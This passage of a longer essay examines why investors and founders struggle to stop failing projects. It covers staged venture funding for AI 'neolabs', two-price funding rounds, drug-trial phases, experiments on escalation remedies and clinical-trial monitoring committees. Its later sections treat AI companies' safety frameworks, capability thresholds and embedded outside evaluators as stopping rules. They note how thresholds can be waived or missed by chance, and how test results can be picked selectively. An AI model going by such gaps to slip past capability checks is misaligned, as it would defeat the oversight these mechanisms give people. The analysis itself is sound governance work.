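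$$-100 + 0.2 \times (0.5 \times 5{,}000 - 900) = 220$$

The whole improvement comes from saving $900 million in the 80% of cases where it would achieve nothing.

However, investors may not stop. If they go on after bad results with probability $q$, the project is worth

$$220 - 720q$$

which is below zero once $q$ passes about 31%. So investors who pull out after two out of every three bad results still lose money on average.

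A test that hopeless projects can pass is just as expensive. If investors always follow the results but 31% of hopeless projects pass, investors waste the $900 million just as often. A test that is too harsh costs them less in this example. If half of the promising projects failed by mistake, investors would still gain $60 million on average.

A bigger prize can reverse this. If success paid $20 billion, turning down a promising project would cost far more than funding a hopeless one, and even investors who committed everything at the start would gain $1 billion on average. Investors who expect an enormous prize from frontier AI therefore have a sensible reason to be lenient, although they would be equally lenient if they had overestimated the prize.

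The results also have to arrive before most of the money is spent. If the first part cost $900 million and the second $100 million, stopping after bad results would reduce the average loss only from $500 million to $420 million.

Funding in stages also has drawbacks. *Ethnic Ties in US Venture Capital Stage Financing* lists the expense of negotiating each round, lost economies of scale, pressure for short-term results, and too little investment in young companies. An AI company might, for instance, get a discount for ordering all its computing power at once. But in the $1 billion example, the discount would have to cut the whole project's cost to $280 million for committing all the money at the start to be as good as being able to stop after bad results.

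A good project can also fail to get its next payment because investors have lost interest in the whole industry. If that happened to 30% of the promising projects, the average gain would fall from $220 million to $124 million. Raising several years' money at once partly insures founders against this, so founders who do it aren't necessarily overconfident.

### When investors pay in stages

Investors seem to check most often where a founder could most easily waste their money unnoticed. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored more often in industries with few physical assets, heavy research spending and market values that depended on future growth.

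All three describe a neolab well, so by this logic its investors should fund it in unusually short stages. Many instead give it enough money to last several years. One explanation is the founders' bargaining power, and another is that a serious experiment in frontier AI can cost so much that even the first stage has to be large.

In *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing*, Tian (2011) found that investors located farther from a company used more funding rounds, put less money into each and left less time between them. Staging was associated with a better chance of going public and of surviving afterwards, but only for companies far from their investor. Staging may therefore partly replace visits. An investor who visits every week presumably learns less from a formal review, although visits can't show whether a training method will work at an untried scale.

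Staging also makes it harder for a founder to threaten to leave. If investors have paid out $1 billion and the company's value depends on her, she can demand better terms by threatening to go elsewhere. If they have paid out only $100 million of that, they have less to lose and she has a reason to stay for the remaining $900 million. At neolabs, where larger companies regularly hire away whole teams, this could be worth as much to investors as the option to stop funding.

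### Investors who keep paying

Venture investors often avoid ending bad investments, even though about a third of their investments fail and they decide at every round whether to continue. *Throwing good money after bad* (Guler, 2007) examined why this happens despite their experience and their interest in profit. According to a summary by a colleague of Guler's in the newsletter Thought Sparks, investors became less likely to end an investment for poor performance as the rounds went on, even though expected returns fell.

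At each round, Guler compares the chance that the investor pulls out with the chance that the company eventually succeeds, for instance by going public. If investors learn from each round and act on what they learn, they should be more likely to pull out when the chance of success falls.

The test isn't conclusive, because a lower chance of success can still justify another payment if there is less left to pay. Suppose one company needs $50 million for a 30% chance of a $100 million sale, and another needs only $10 million for a 20% chance of the same sale. Investors should refuse the first and fund the second. Later rounds are usually larger than early ones, which weakens this objection, but researchers would need to know the remaining costs to rule it out.

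In *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, Devigne, Manigart and Wright used the same method to study 684 technology companies in seven European countries that first raised venture capital between 1994 and 2004. Domestic investors tended to keep funding companies whose prospects had worsened. Foreign investors decided more rationally when to stop, even when they invested through a local office.

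Devigne and his colleagues suggest that foreign investors are less attached to the founder and care less about what the local business community thinks. Staff in their local offices do get attached to founders and care about local opinion, but executives from the foreign head office usually sit on the committee that approves each payment. The researchers think this protects the local offices from escalation, though they inferred it from the pattern of exits and did not observe any committees.

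Foreign investors differed in other ways. Before investing in one of these companies, the median domestic investor had backed four others, the median investor from abroad 17, and the median local office of a foreign firm 78. The researchers allowed for experience, but probably couldn't allow for everything that comes with it. The companies that local offices abandoned had also received 1.70 rounds from them on average, compared with 1.35 for companies that investors abandoned from abroad. (Local offices took part in more rounds generally, so this doesn't contradict the main result, but it makes it less tidy.)

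Devigne and colleagues' definition of quitting would also work badly for neolabs. They count an investment as ended if the company raises no more money for 1,888 days, or just over five years. A neolab that raised enough money for six years in one round would look abandoned by its investors.

Stopping sooner doesn't necessarily earn foreign investors more. *Cross Border Venture Capital Investments* compared deals worldwide from 1971 to 2009 and found that foreign investments earned significantly less than equivalent domestic ones. Foreign investors may choose worse companies, help them less, or abandon some good companies too early.

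Part of the escalation may come from contracts rather than attachment. Under a "pay-to-play" clause, an investor who skips a later round loses some rights or a large part of its stake. If putting in $2 million would return only $1.5 million on average, but refusing would cost the investor $3 million, it should invest, even though the $2 million is a bad investment for the company's backers as a group. Devigne and colleagues mention a clause that has the opposite effect, protecting an investor from embarrassment if a company it gave up on later becomes a great success.

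Reputation also matters, because many venture investors think they should stand by a company in hard times. In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), the venture investor Fred Wilson wrote that his firm had followed every one of its seed investments with another round. A few of these follow-on investments were marginal or plainly bad. The firm knowingly made these few mostly to protect its reputation, and deliberately kept them small. So $q$ was 100% at that stage, but the policy may still have been good business, because founders choose investors partly by how they treat companies in trouble. The same policy would be much harder to afford at a neolab, where the next payment might be $900 million.

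Devigne and colleagues also cite Birmingham, Busenitz and Arthurs (2003) for the view that venture investors are prone to escalating their commitment. In *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler found that venture firms differed in how well they ended failing investments, but not in how well they managed successful ones. Firms with more experience and fewer spare resources were better at ending them, and this skill predicted long-run performance. Guler (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, suggests that signs of failure are harder to read than signs of progress.

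If that carries over to AI, it is discouraging, because hardly anyone has experience ending a failing neolab, and funds that can invest hundreds of millions of dollars at a time are not short of resources.

### What drug companies do between trials

Drug development is the closest comparison for frontier AI, because a company in either field may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on research before it sells anything. Human trials have three main phases. Phase I mostly tests safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing treatment in many patients.

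Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with young ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs had much less promising results in Phase II and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. The pattern was stronger among young companies with a lot of cash.

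Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of young companies are reluctant to give up their only viable drug, even when dropping it would be better for shareholders. Managers at mature companies can drop a weak drug because they have others to work on.

The difference in success rates doesn't prove this by itself. Suppose each group has 100 drugs, of which 30 work. The mature companies test 50 drugs in Phase II, including 25 that work, and the young companies test 80, including 28 that work. The success rates are 50% and 35%, but the young companies have found three more good drugs by running 30 more trials. If each trial costs $20 million, the extra trials are worthwhile as long as a good drug is worth more than $200 million at that point, so the mature companies may be giving up too easily.

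The finding about cash is harder to explain away, since a drug doesn't become more promising because its owner has money. But some young companies without cash may have dropped good drugs that they couldn't afford to test. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, an analysis of more than 3,000 American drug projects, also stresses that companies choose which compounds to test partly by how profitable the market looks. A mature company might therefore drop a drug that works because too few patients need it.

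Like the young companies that did worst, a neolab often has one main idea and a lot of cash. But its founder should find it easier to stop a failing project, because the researchers and chips can be moved to a new idea. Stopping would be easier still if the lab had several lines of research from the start, as mature drug companies do.

The young companies in this study already had an established series of tests with fairly clear results, which many people want for AI, but they seem to have escalated anyway. A company with enough cash for the next phase can pay for it without asking anyone, so good tests may achieve little unless investors also hold back the money.

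### Two prices in one month

Many biotech investors do hold back some of the money in a round. Ng writes in *Fundraising 101* that this surprises many first-time founders. In AI, however, the parts of a round often differ mainly in price.

The prices can be far apart, as they were at Ineffable Intelligence. David Silver founded the London company in November 2025 to build systems that learn from their own experience in digital environments, without human data. The figures in the table come from company filings, as reported by Forbes and then in Chinese by 虎嗅网. The last row is derived from the others.

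| | First part | Second part, about a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $11 million | $1.1 billion |
| Valuation before the new money | about $55 million | $4 billion |
| Valuation after it | about $66 million | $5.1 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 17% | 22% |

*Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, gives only the $1.1 billion and the $5.1 billion. If the company issued no other shares between the two parts of the financing, the average price investors paid across both implies a valuation of about $3.2 billion.

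The price of each share rose about 61-fold, slightly less than the valuation before new money did, because the $11 million had itself added to the company's value. If the company is worth its chance of success multiplied by a fixed prize, and the first price was fair, good news could justify this rise only if the chance also rose 61-fold. That is impossible if the chance was above 1.7% to begin with, and even a 1% chance would have had to reach 61% within a month. When the company announced the money, it had no product, no revenue and no public roadmap, according to The Deep Dive's *Ex-DeepMind Researcher Raises $1.1B for AI Startup With No Product* (2026).

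Something other than technical results must therefore explain most of the rise. The funding itself could explain part of it, since a lab that needs $1 billion of computing power is worth little until somebody agrees to pay for it. Zach DeWitt of the venture firm Wing told Forbes that founders need so much money that lead investors can ask for better terms. The lower first price would then partly compensate lead investors for bringing in the others. Sequoia, which invested in both parts, reportedly put in most of its money at the higher price, so it wasn't simply buying at a discount.

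None of this suggests that Silver misjudged his chances. In January his company wrote that a large success requires considerable risk, which someone certain of success would not say. But raising the money in two parts did not test his idea. In the earlier example, investors who pay the second part before seeing any results continue in every case, so they again lose $500 million on average. Nothing public indicates that the $1.1 billion depends on later results, either. If the company has already received all of it, Silver and his board, not the investors, will decide whether to end the project if the results are bad.

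Such rounds are fairly common. In Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures said about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two valuations, and six other investors gave similar estimates. But Sequoia's Shaun Maguire said his firm had done this only five times in his seven years there. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes a three-part round that valued Gimlet Labs, an AI infrastructure startup, at about $3 billion, 16 times its previous recorded valuation.

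A second price can reflect real news. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the law firm Foley, puts the usual gap between the two prices at three to eight weeks and argues that a breakthrough test result or a surprise contract can change an AI company's prospects within days. That is true of some companies, and investors could check by asking what the company learned between the two prices.

People who don't see the terms can easily take the higher price as a sign of progress. StrictlyVC's *OpenAI files not so confidentially to go public* points out that the announced valuation hides how little the lead investor paid on average. Employees who join after the announcement may receive options priced close to the higher figure. If they judge the company's progress by its valuation, they will be slower to notice that its research is failing.

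### Which AI results could serve as trial phases?

Leonis Capital, the investor that counted 119 neolabs, has proposed milestones for four kinds of lab. The table summarizes its analysis, as Sina Tech (新浪科技) published it.

| Cost of proving the idea | Time to sales | Share of money raised | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | 60% | An ability that general AI labs can't copy within one funding cycle |
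| High | Short | 30% | Lasting profit on each sale, or signed orders |
| Low | Short | 8% | Revenue within about 24 months |
| Low | Long | 2% | A verified result that an institution will pay to use |

Outsiders could check signed orders and revenue fairly easily. The first milestone, which covers most of the money, is the hardest to use because investors learn whether rivals can copy an ability only after the rivals have had time to try. By then, the investors may already have paid for the next stage.

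An investor could copy the drug phases more directly for a company with a new training method. The equivalents would be rough, because nobody has established such phases for AI.

| Trial phase | Possible equivalent for a training method |
|---|---|
| I | The method works in small runs, and outsiders can repeat the result |
| II | Its advantage over the standard method lasts as the runs get 10 and 100 times larger |
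| III | A full-size model beats the best alternative on tests that the company has not seen |

The second phase would probably matter most, because a method can beat the standard one at every size tested and still lose its advantage at larger sizes. Suppose a new method needs ten times less computing power than the standard one in runs that cost $1 million, and five times less in runs that cost $10 million. It has passed both tests, but if its advantage keeps halving with each tenfold increase in cost, it will be 2.5 times at $100 million and only 1.25 times at $1 billion. A milestone should therefore depend on the trend as well as the latest result, and investors would want a third data point before trusting the trend.

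For Ineffable, the test could use digital environments its system had never encountered, with no human examples and a fixed amount of computing power. Silver's earlier systems at DeepMind played Go and chess, which have clear winners. A system meant to learn about everything has no such obvious score, so the company and its investors would have to agree on one beforehand.

It also matters who picks the measures. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the founder can run ten independent tests and report the best result, the method has a 40% chance of passing at least one. That is above the 31% at which the project in the first example loses money. This can happen without dishonesty, because a founder who believes in her method will naturally think that the test it passed is the one that matters.

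Some of the largest AI financings are paid in stages, but the conditions have little to do with research results. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't change its legal structure by the end of the year. That September, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt of computing capacity came into use. Under a condition like Nvidia's, the next payment depends on the company having spent the last one, so the company could meet it even if its models weren't improving.

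Tying payments to capability tests could also make a company less safe. A founder with three months of cash left before a test has a reason to move people from safety work to training. If investors also require a safety test at that stage, failing it should hold back only the money for the larger training run, so that the company can still pay to fix the problems.

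## Which decision rules make it easier to stop?

In experiments on escalation of commitment, the two most effective remedies have been having somebody else set a stopping rule in advance and giving the decision to a new person. Even then, many people carried on with failing projects. Better information and self-set rules have usually helped less. This is a problem for AI companies, which mostly write their own stopping rules, decide when they apply, and can change them.

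### Eleven remedies

In 1992 Simonson and Staw published the first experiment to compare several remedies for escalation of commitment. People invested in a plan, learned that it was going badly, and then decided how much more to invest. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) describes the six remedies the experiment tested. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies on senior executives deciding whether to drop a failing new product.

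| Remedy | Tested by | Effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum targets in advance | Simonson and Staw | Reduced it |
| Judge people by how they decide | Simonson and Staw | Reduced it |
| Ease the pressure to justify the first decision | Simonson and Staw | Reduced it |
| List the pros and cons of each option | Simonson and Staw | No clear reduction |
| Tell people that their decisions reveal their ability | Simonson and Staw | No clear reduction |
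| Judge people by the results of their first decision | Simonson and Staw | Increased it |
| Highlight uncertainty and possible losses | Boulding and colleagues | Little reduction |
| Highlight what else the money could do | Boulding and colleagues | Little reduction |
| Choose one's own stopping rule at launch | Boulding and colleagues | Little reduction |
| Accept a fixed stopping rule at launch | Boulding and colleagues | Reduced it |
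| Bring in a new decision-maker | Boulding and colleagues | Reduced it slightly more |

In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) report that 27 of 41 executives in the control condition dropped the product. In the other conditions, between 45% and 100% continued. None of the remedies reduced escalation to the control level, so even the best one apparently left nearly half of the executives continuing.

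All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial figures chose to stop. About a third of the control group did not, which suggests that some people misread the numbers. A fixed rule could help them too, because they would only have to compare one result with one threshold.

The two experiments had different results for self-set targets. Simonson and Staw's participants wrote down their own minimum targets and then invested less after bad news, whereas the executives' own rules had little effect, and some executives ignored the rule they had chosen. Perhaps senior managers are more used to making exceptions. Pala and colleagues also report that the executives kept escalating if they believed they could control the uncertainties. A founder who believes this can accept a stopping rule in January and decide in June that it doesn't apply, because she knows what went wrong and thinks she can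 fix it.

### Judging the process instead of the result

Judging founders by how they decide may not make it easier for them to stop. In theory, a founder who expects questions about her reasoning, rather than blame for a failed project, has more reason to look at the evidence and less reason to keep the project alive. But after the original study reported this effect, other researchers twice failed to reproduce it. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. Their second held people accountable more forcefully and used a larger sample, but also found no effect.

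Moser, Wolff and Soucek's *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* suggests that process accountability takes time to work. Participants mentored an imaginary trainee through eight stages, received mostly bad reports, and could keep, dismiss or transfer him at each stage. Some expected to explain their decision process to an expert committee, which made them more willing to give up on him, especially at later stages, presumably because people who must give good reasons want to collect information first.

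The study had only 76 students in three groups, so its result is weak evidence to set against two failed replications. The delay would also be expensive for a neolab. If each stage is a $100 million training run, a founder who needs three more stages to feel well informed would spend $300 million before she could explain her decision.

The case for better information is slightly stronger than the executives' results suggest. Pala and colleagues had students invest up to €1 million in a supermarket's discount strategy, told them it was failing, and asked them to invest again. Students given no help invested €624,000 on average the second time. Those given a list of important factors invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how such factors affect one another invested €433,000. But the analysis included only 116 students, and the overall difference in investment narrowly missed statistical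 significance.

### What a new decision-maker changes

Somebody new has no past decision to defend, but Biyalogorsky and colleagues found a different reason to bring one in. They gave 142 MBA students and midlevel managers a case about a company launching an improved truck valve. Some participants made the launch decision themselves and stood to gain a promotion from it. The others only gave their opinion of the product's prospects, and a boss decided. Two years later in the case, the valve was selling badly because of a production problem that nobody could correct, and the company stood to make more by selling the equipment than by continuing.

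Of the 130 people who had favored the launch or seemed likely to, 68 (52%) chose to continue. Those who had made the launch decision continued more often, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the product. People continued mainly because they had liked the product at the start and didn't change their minds enough.

They seem to have counted their first impression twice. In the earlier example, a founder who expected 100 customers should have lowered her forecast to 70 after a trial pointed to 40. But if her enthusiasm also leads her to explain away the worst of the trial, she might read it as pointing to 70. She would then average that with her original 100 and forecast 85, and each step would feel to her like a fair compromise.

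This is one laboratory study, and its participants had all thought about the product before the launch, so it can't show how people completely new to the project would behave. If its finding is right, a new decision-maker helps only if she didn't share the original hopes for the project. A co-founder who takes over a failing research program has probably believed in it for years, and so has an investor who joined the board because of it.

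The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) studied a working organization and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. Banks also recognized more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. However, *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that new decision-makers can escalate commitment to a predecessor's failing project, notably when they feel connected to the predecessor. That connection would be hard to avoid at a startup where everybody admires the founder.

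### Rules that people only just miss

A stopping rule can even backfire. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave MBA students a version of the valve case. Some learned that the product needed a market share of at least 25%, and others were given no minimum. All of them then learned that its share had slipped to 23.75%. A second experiment set the minimum at 10% and the actual share at 9.5%. The table shows how many continued with the product.

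| | Rule narrowly missed | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, launched the product themselves | 77% | 67% |
| First experiment, new to the decision | 69% | 36% |
| Second experiment, launched the product themselves | 65% | 60% |
| Second experiment, new to the decision | 56% | 25% |

The rule had little effect on people who had launched the product, but it roughly doubled the share of newcomers who continued, which removed most of the advantage of bringing in somebody new. Liang argues that the minimum became a goal in itself, and that people try harder when a goal is close.

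Students may also have inferred from the 25% minimum that the company would accept 25%, which made 23.75% look less bad. Without the rule, they could compare 23.75% only with the company's higher forecast. Either way, the students could break the rule without consequences. A rule that someone else applied might have worked better, and so might one that released no more money until the board had voted again.

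Near misses are likely in AI research, because founders set ambitious targets and there is usually one more adjustment to try. A board could decide in advance what happens after a near miss. For example, it might allow one more run on a fixed budget, with no further extensions.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

All of these experiments used imaginary companies. In 2020, Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues published a randomized trial with 116 real Italian startups. Every founder attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught one group to work like scientists by writing down why the idea should succeed, deriving hypotheses that could be proven false, and testing them rigorously.

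Over about a year, these founders' companies performed better, and the founders switched to a different idea more often. They were not more likely to drop out in the early stages. In a larger 2024 study, which combined four trials with 759 companies in total, the training did make founders more likely to end their projects. It also seemed to lead them to make a few major changes of direction rather than none or many.

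These trials are the best evidence that founders can learn to stop, because they studied real companies and assigned the training at random. Stopping more often isn't necessarily an improvement, since some of the abandoned ideas may have been good. The trained founders' better performance in the first trial suggests that they chose well on the whole. But most companies this young have little revenue, so a few successes can greatly raise the average.

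The Utah study is a reason for caution about such training. Effort put into testing was associated with less overestimation, but effort put into explaining the business was associated with more. A founder who writes an appealing theory but doesn't test it could overestimate more after the training than before.

The training also may not add much at a neolab, where many founders have spent their careers testing hypotheses, though they may not apply the same standards to their own company. A researcher who would reject a paper for reporting only its best experiment may still do the same when pitching to investors. The Italian founders could often test an idea by talking to customers for a few weeks, while the decisive experiment at a neolab may use up most of the money.

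### How clinical trials stop

Medicine has gone furthest in taking the decision to stop away from enthusiasts. In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results while the trial is running. It usually has a handful of members, including doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. They don't run the trial and should have no significant financial interest in the drug.

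Patients, their doctors and the company paying for the trial normally don't know who is receiving the drug and who the comparison treatment. A separate statistician prepares the results for each group and shows them only to the committee, which can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The company formally decides, but it would take a large legal and ethical risk by ignoring a warning about patients' safety.

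Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib shows how much it can help to have a committee, rather than a company's leaders, review the results. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and at the end of November 2006 its leaders were still telling investors how important it would be. Two days later the trial's monitoring committee reported 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group, in a trial of about 15,000 people. Pfizer stopped at once. Its leaders may have been sincere in what they told investors, since they hadn't seen the deaths by group. Because the committee assessed the data, recognizing the bad news didn't depend on the leaders' objectivity.

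The committee needs a rule for how bad or good the results must be. Researchers summarize the results as a score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. For a single look at the data, they usually require a score above 1.96 or below −1.96, which a useless drug would reach 5% of the time by luck. If they look five times and stop at the first such score, that chance rises to 14%. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, demands much stronger evidence early on. With five evenly spaced looks, the score needed at look $k$ is

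$$z_k = 2.04\sqrt{\frac{5}{k}}$$

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

The chance of a false positive is then 5% over the whole trial. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because exposing more patients to a dangerous drug is worse than giving up on a useful one. An AI company could likewise halt a release on weaker evidence than it requires to call a model safe.

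Trials can also stop because they have become hopeless, which is closer to a founder's usual problem. Suppose a trial is halfway through, its score so far is $Z$, and the company expected a final score of $\theta$ when it planned the trial. The chance that the final score will exceed 1.96 is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.71Z + 0.5\theta - 1.96}{0.71}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A company that designed its trial to have a 90% chance of success expected a $\theta$ of about 3.24. If $Z$ is only 0.3, the formula gives a 43% chance. But that assumes the second half will go as well as the company originally hoped. The results so far point to a final score of only about 0.42, and with that figure in place of $\theta$ the chance is 1.5%.

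The same data can justify continuing or stopping, depending on how much weight the original forecast still deserves. Committees often look at both the forecast and the data. People in the valve experiment gave the forecast too much weight, and a founder who was too sure of her forecast's accuracy would do the same.

No experiment has compared similar trials with and without a committee to see which ones stop at the right time, so the case for these committees rests mostly on logic and on episodes like Pfizer's. A neolab would also find the arrangement hard to copy completely, because it can't hide a training run's progress from the researchers running it. But it could let an outsider keep the final test secret, and it could agree with its board beforehand on the test dates and the score that would end the project.

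### AI safety frameworks as stopping rules

Several AI companies have published frameworks for what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. How well these work as stopping rules depends on whether anyone can measure the capability threshold, who judges whether a model has crossed it, and who can waive it.

| Framework | Can anyone measure the threshold? | Who judges? | Who can change or waive it? |
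|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Partly, with tests that stand in for abilities described in words | The company | The board, after consulting the company's trust |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | Partly, in the same way | The company's leaders, advised by an internal group | The company, including in response to a rival's release |
| Magic, 2024 | Yes, a score on a coding test | The company | The company |
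| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | No | The company | The company |

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, included a promise to pause if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safeguards. The framework did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. The students did the opposite after a near miss. The framework never seems to have led to a pause, though.

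In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while competitors went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company also said that the science of testing models was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Both reasons could be correct. But the first, like the models of racing, depends on rivals continuing regardless, and a pause might instead persuade them to stop or push governments to act. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous could equally justify a stricter rule, as it does in trials that stop sooner for harm than for benefit.

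Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that he understood the change but worried about danger building up gradually, without a single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold is meant to provide that moment. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision as one reason. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

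The decision shows the weakness of self-set rules, because the people who wanted to build the next model could also decide that the rule no longer made sense. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic was overconfident or escalating their commitment. A company with accurate beliefs might drop a promise that its rivals never matched, and announcing the change is better than quietly ignoring the rule, as some of the executives did.

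OpenAI's 2025 framework contained a similar exception from the start, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed agreed limits before each step up in capability. Limits that also bound rivals would answer Anthropic's main objection, and a limit set by several parties is closer to the predetermined rule that worked on the executives. Someone other than the company would still need to judge whether it had reached a limit. If each company decided for itself, the most optimistic one would tend to go ahead first.

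### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

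These evaluators resemble a data monitoring committee in that they don't profit directly from a release. The main difference is that a monitoring committee sees results hidden from the company, while an embedded evaluator sees at most what the company already has. If the company runs the tests first, its leaders will have formed an opinion before the evaluators report anything. The companies also announced access and a right to publish, but no right to stop anything.

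Publication could still restrain a founder who would be embarrassed to overrule a public warning. The size of this effect is uncertain because experiments on accountability have produced conflicting results. A delay could also matter, since a report published in August can't influence a model released in June, only the next release.

### What small developers have

Magic, an American coding startup, is the clearest example of a small developer with a stopping rule. In 2024, when it had around two dozen employees, it promised to introduce a full set of tests for dangerous abilities once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If the tests weren't ready by then, it would halt development until they were.

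A threshold like that is easy to check, but a model can score below it by luck. Suppose a model can solve 55% of such problems. On a sample of 100, it has a 13% chance of scoring below 50%. A company that ran the test three times on different samples and relied on the lowest score would have a 35% chance of staying under its own threshold. It should therefore fix the number of tests in advance, or act when the score comes within a few points of the threshold. Coding skill is also only a rough guide to danger, because a model built for biology could score badly and still be dangerous.

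Other small companies have made looser promises. When Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024, it said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety "always remains ahead". This seems to commit the company to stopping if safety falls behind, but nobody outside could tell when it had broken that commitment. In 2025 Thinking Machines promised to prevent misuse of its models and to share safety methods, but didn't say when it would stop.

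At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The signatories included smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, which published a framework in early 2025. Magic joined later. Most of today's neolabs didn't exist when the companies signed. Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop have no well-known framework, and no neolab is known to have an embedded evaluator.

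Cost is part of the explanation. At Discovery Loop, six resident evaluators would mean about one for every seven employees. But monitoring committees in medicine are part-time and may meet only a few times a year. Several neolabs could share such a committee, as long as its members had no stake in any of the labs. Each lab could agree on a threshold with the committee before starting its next large training run.
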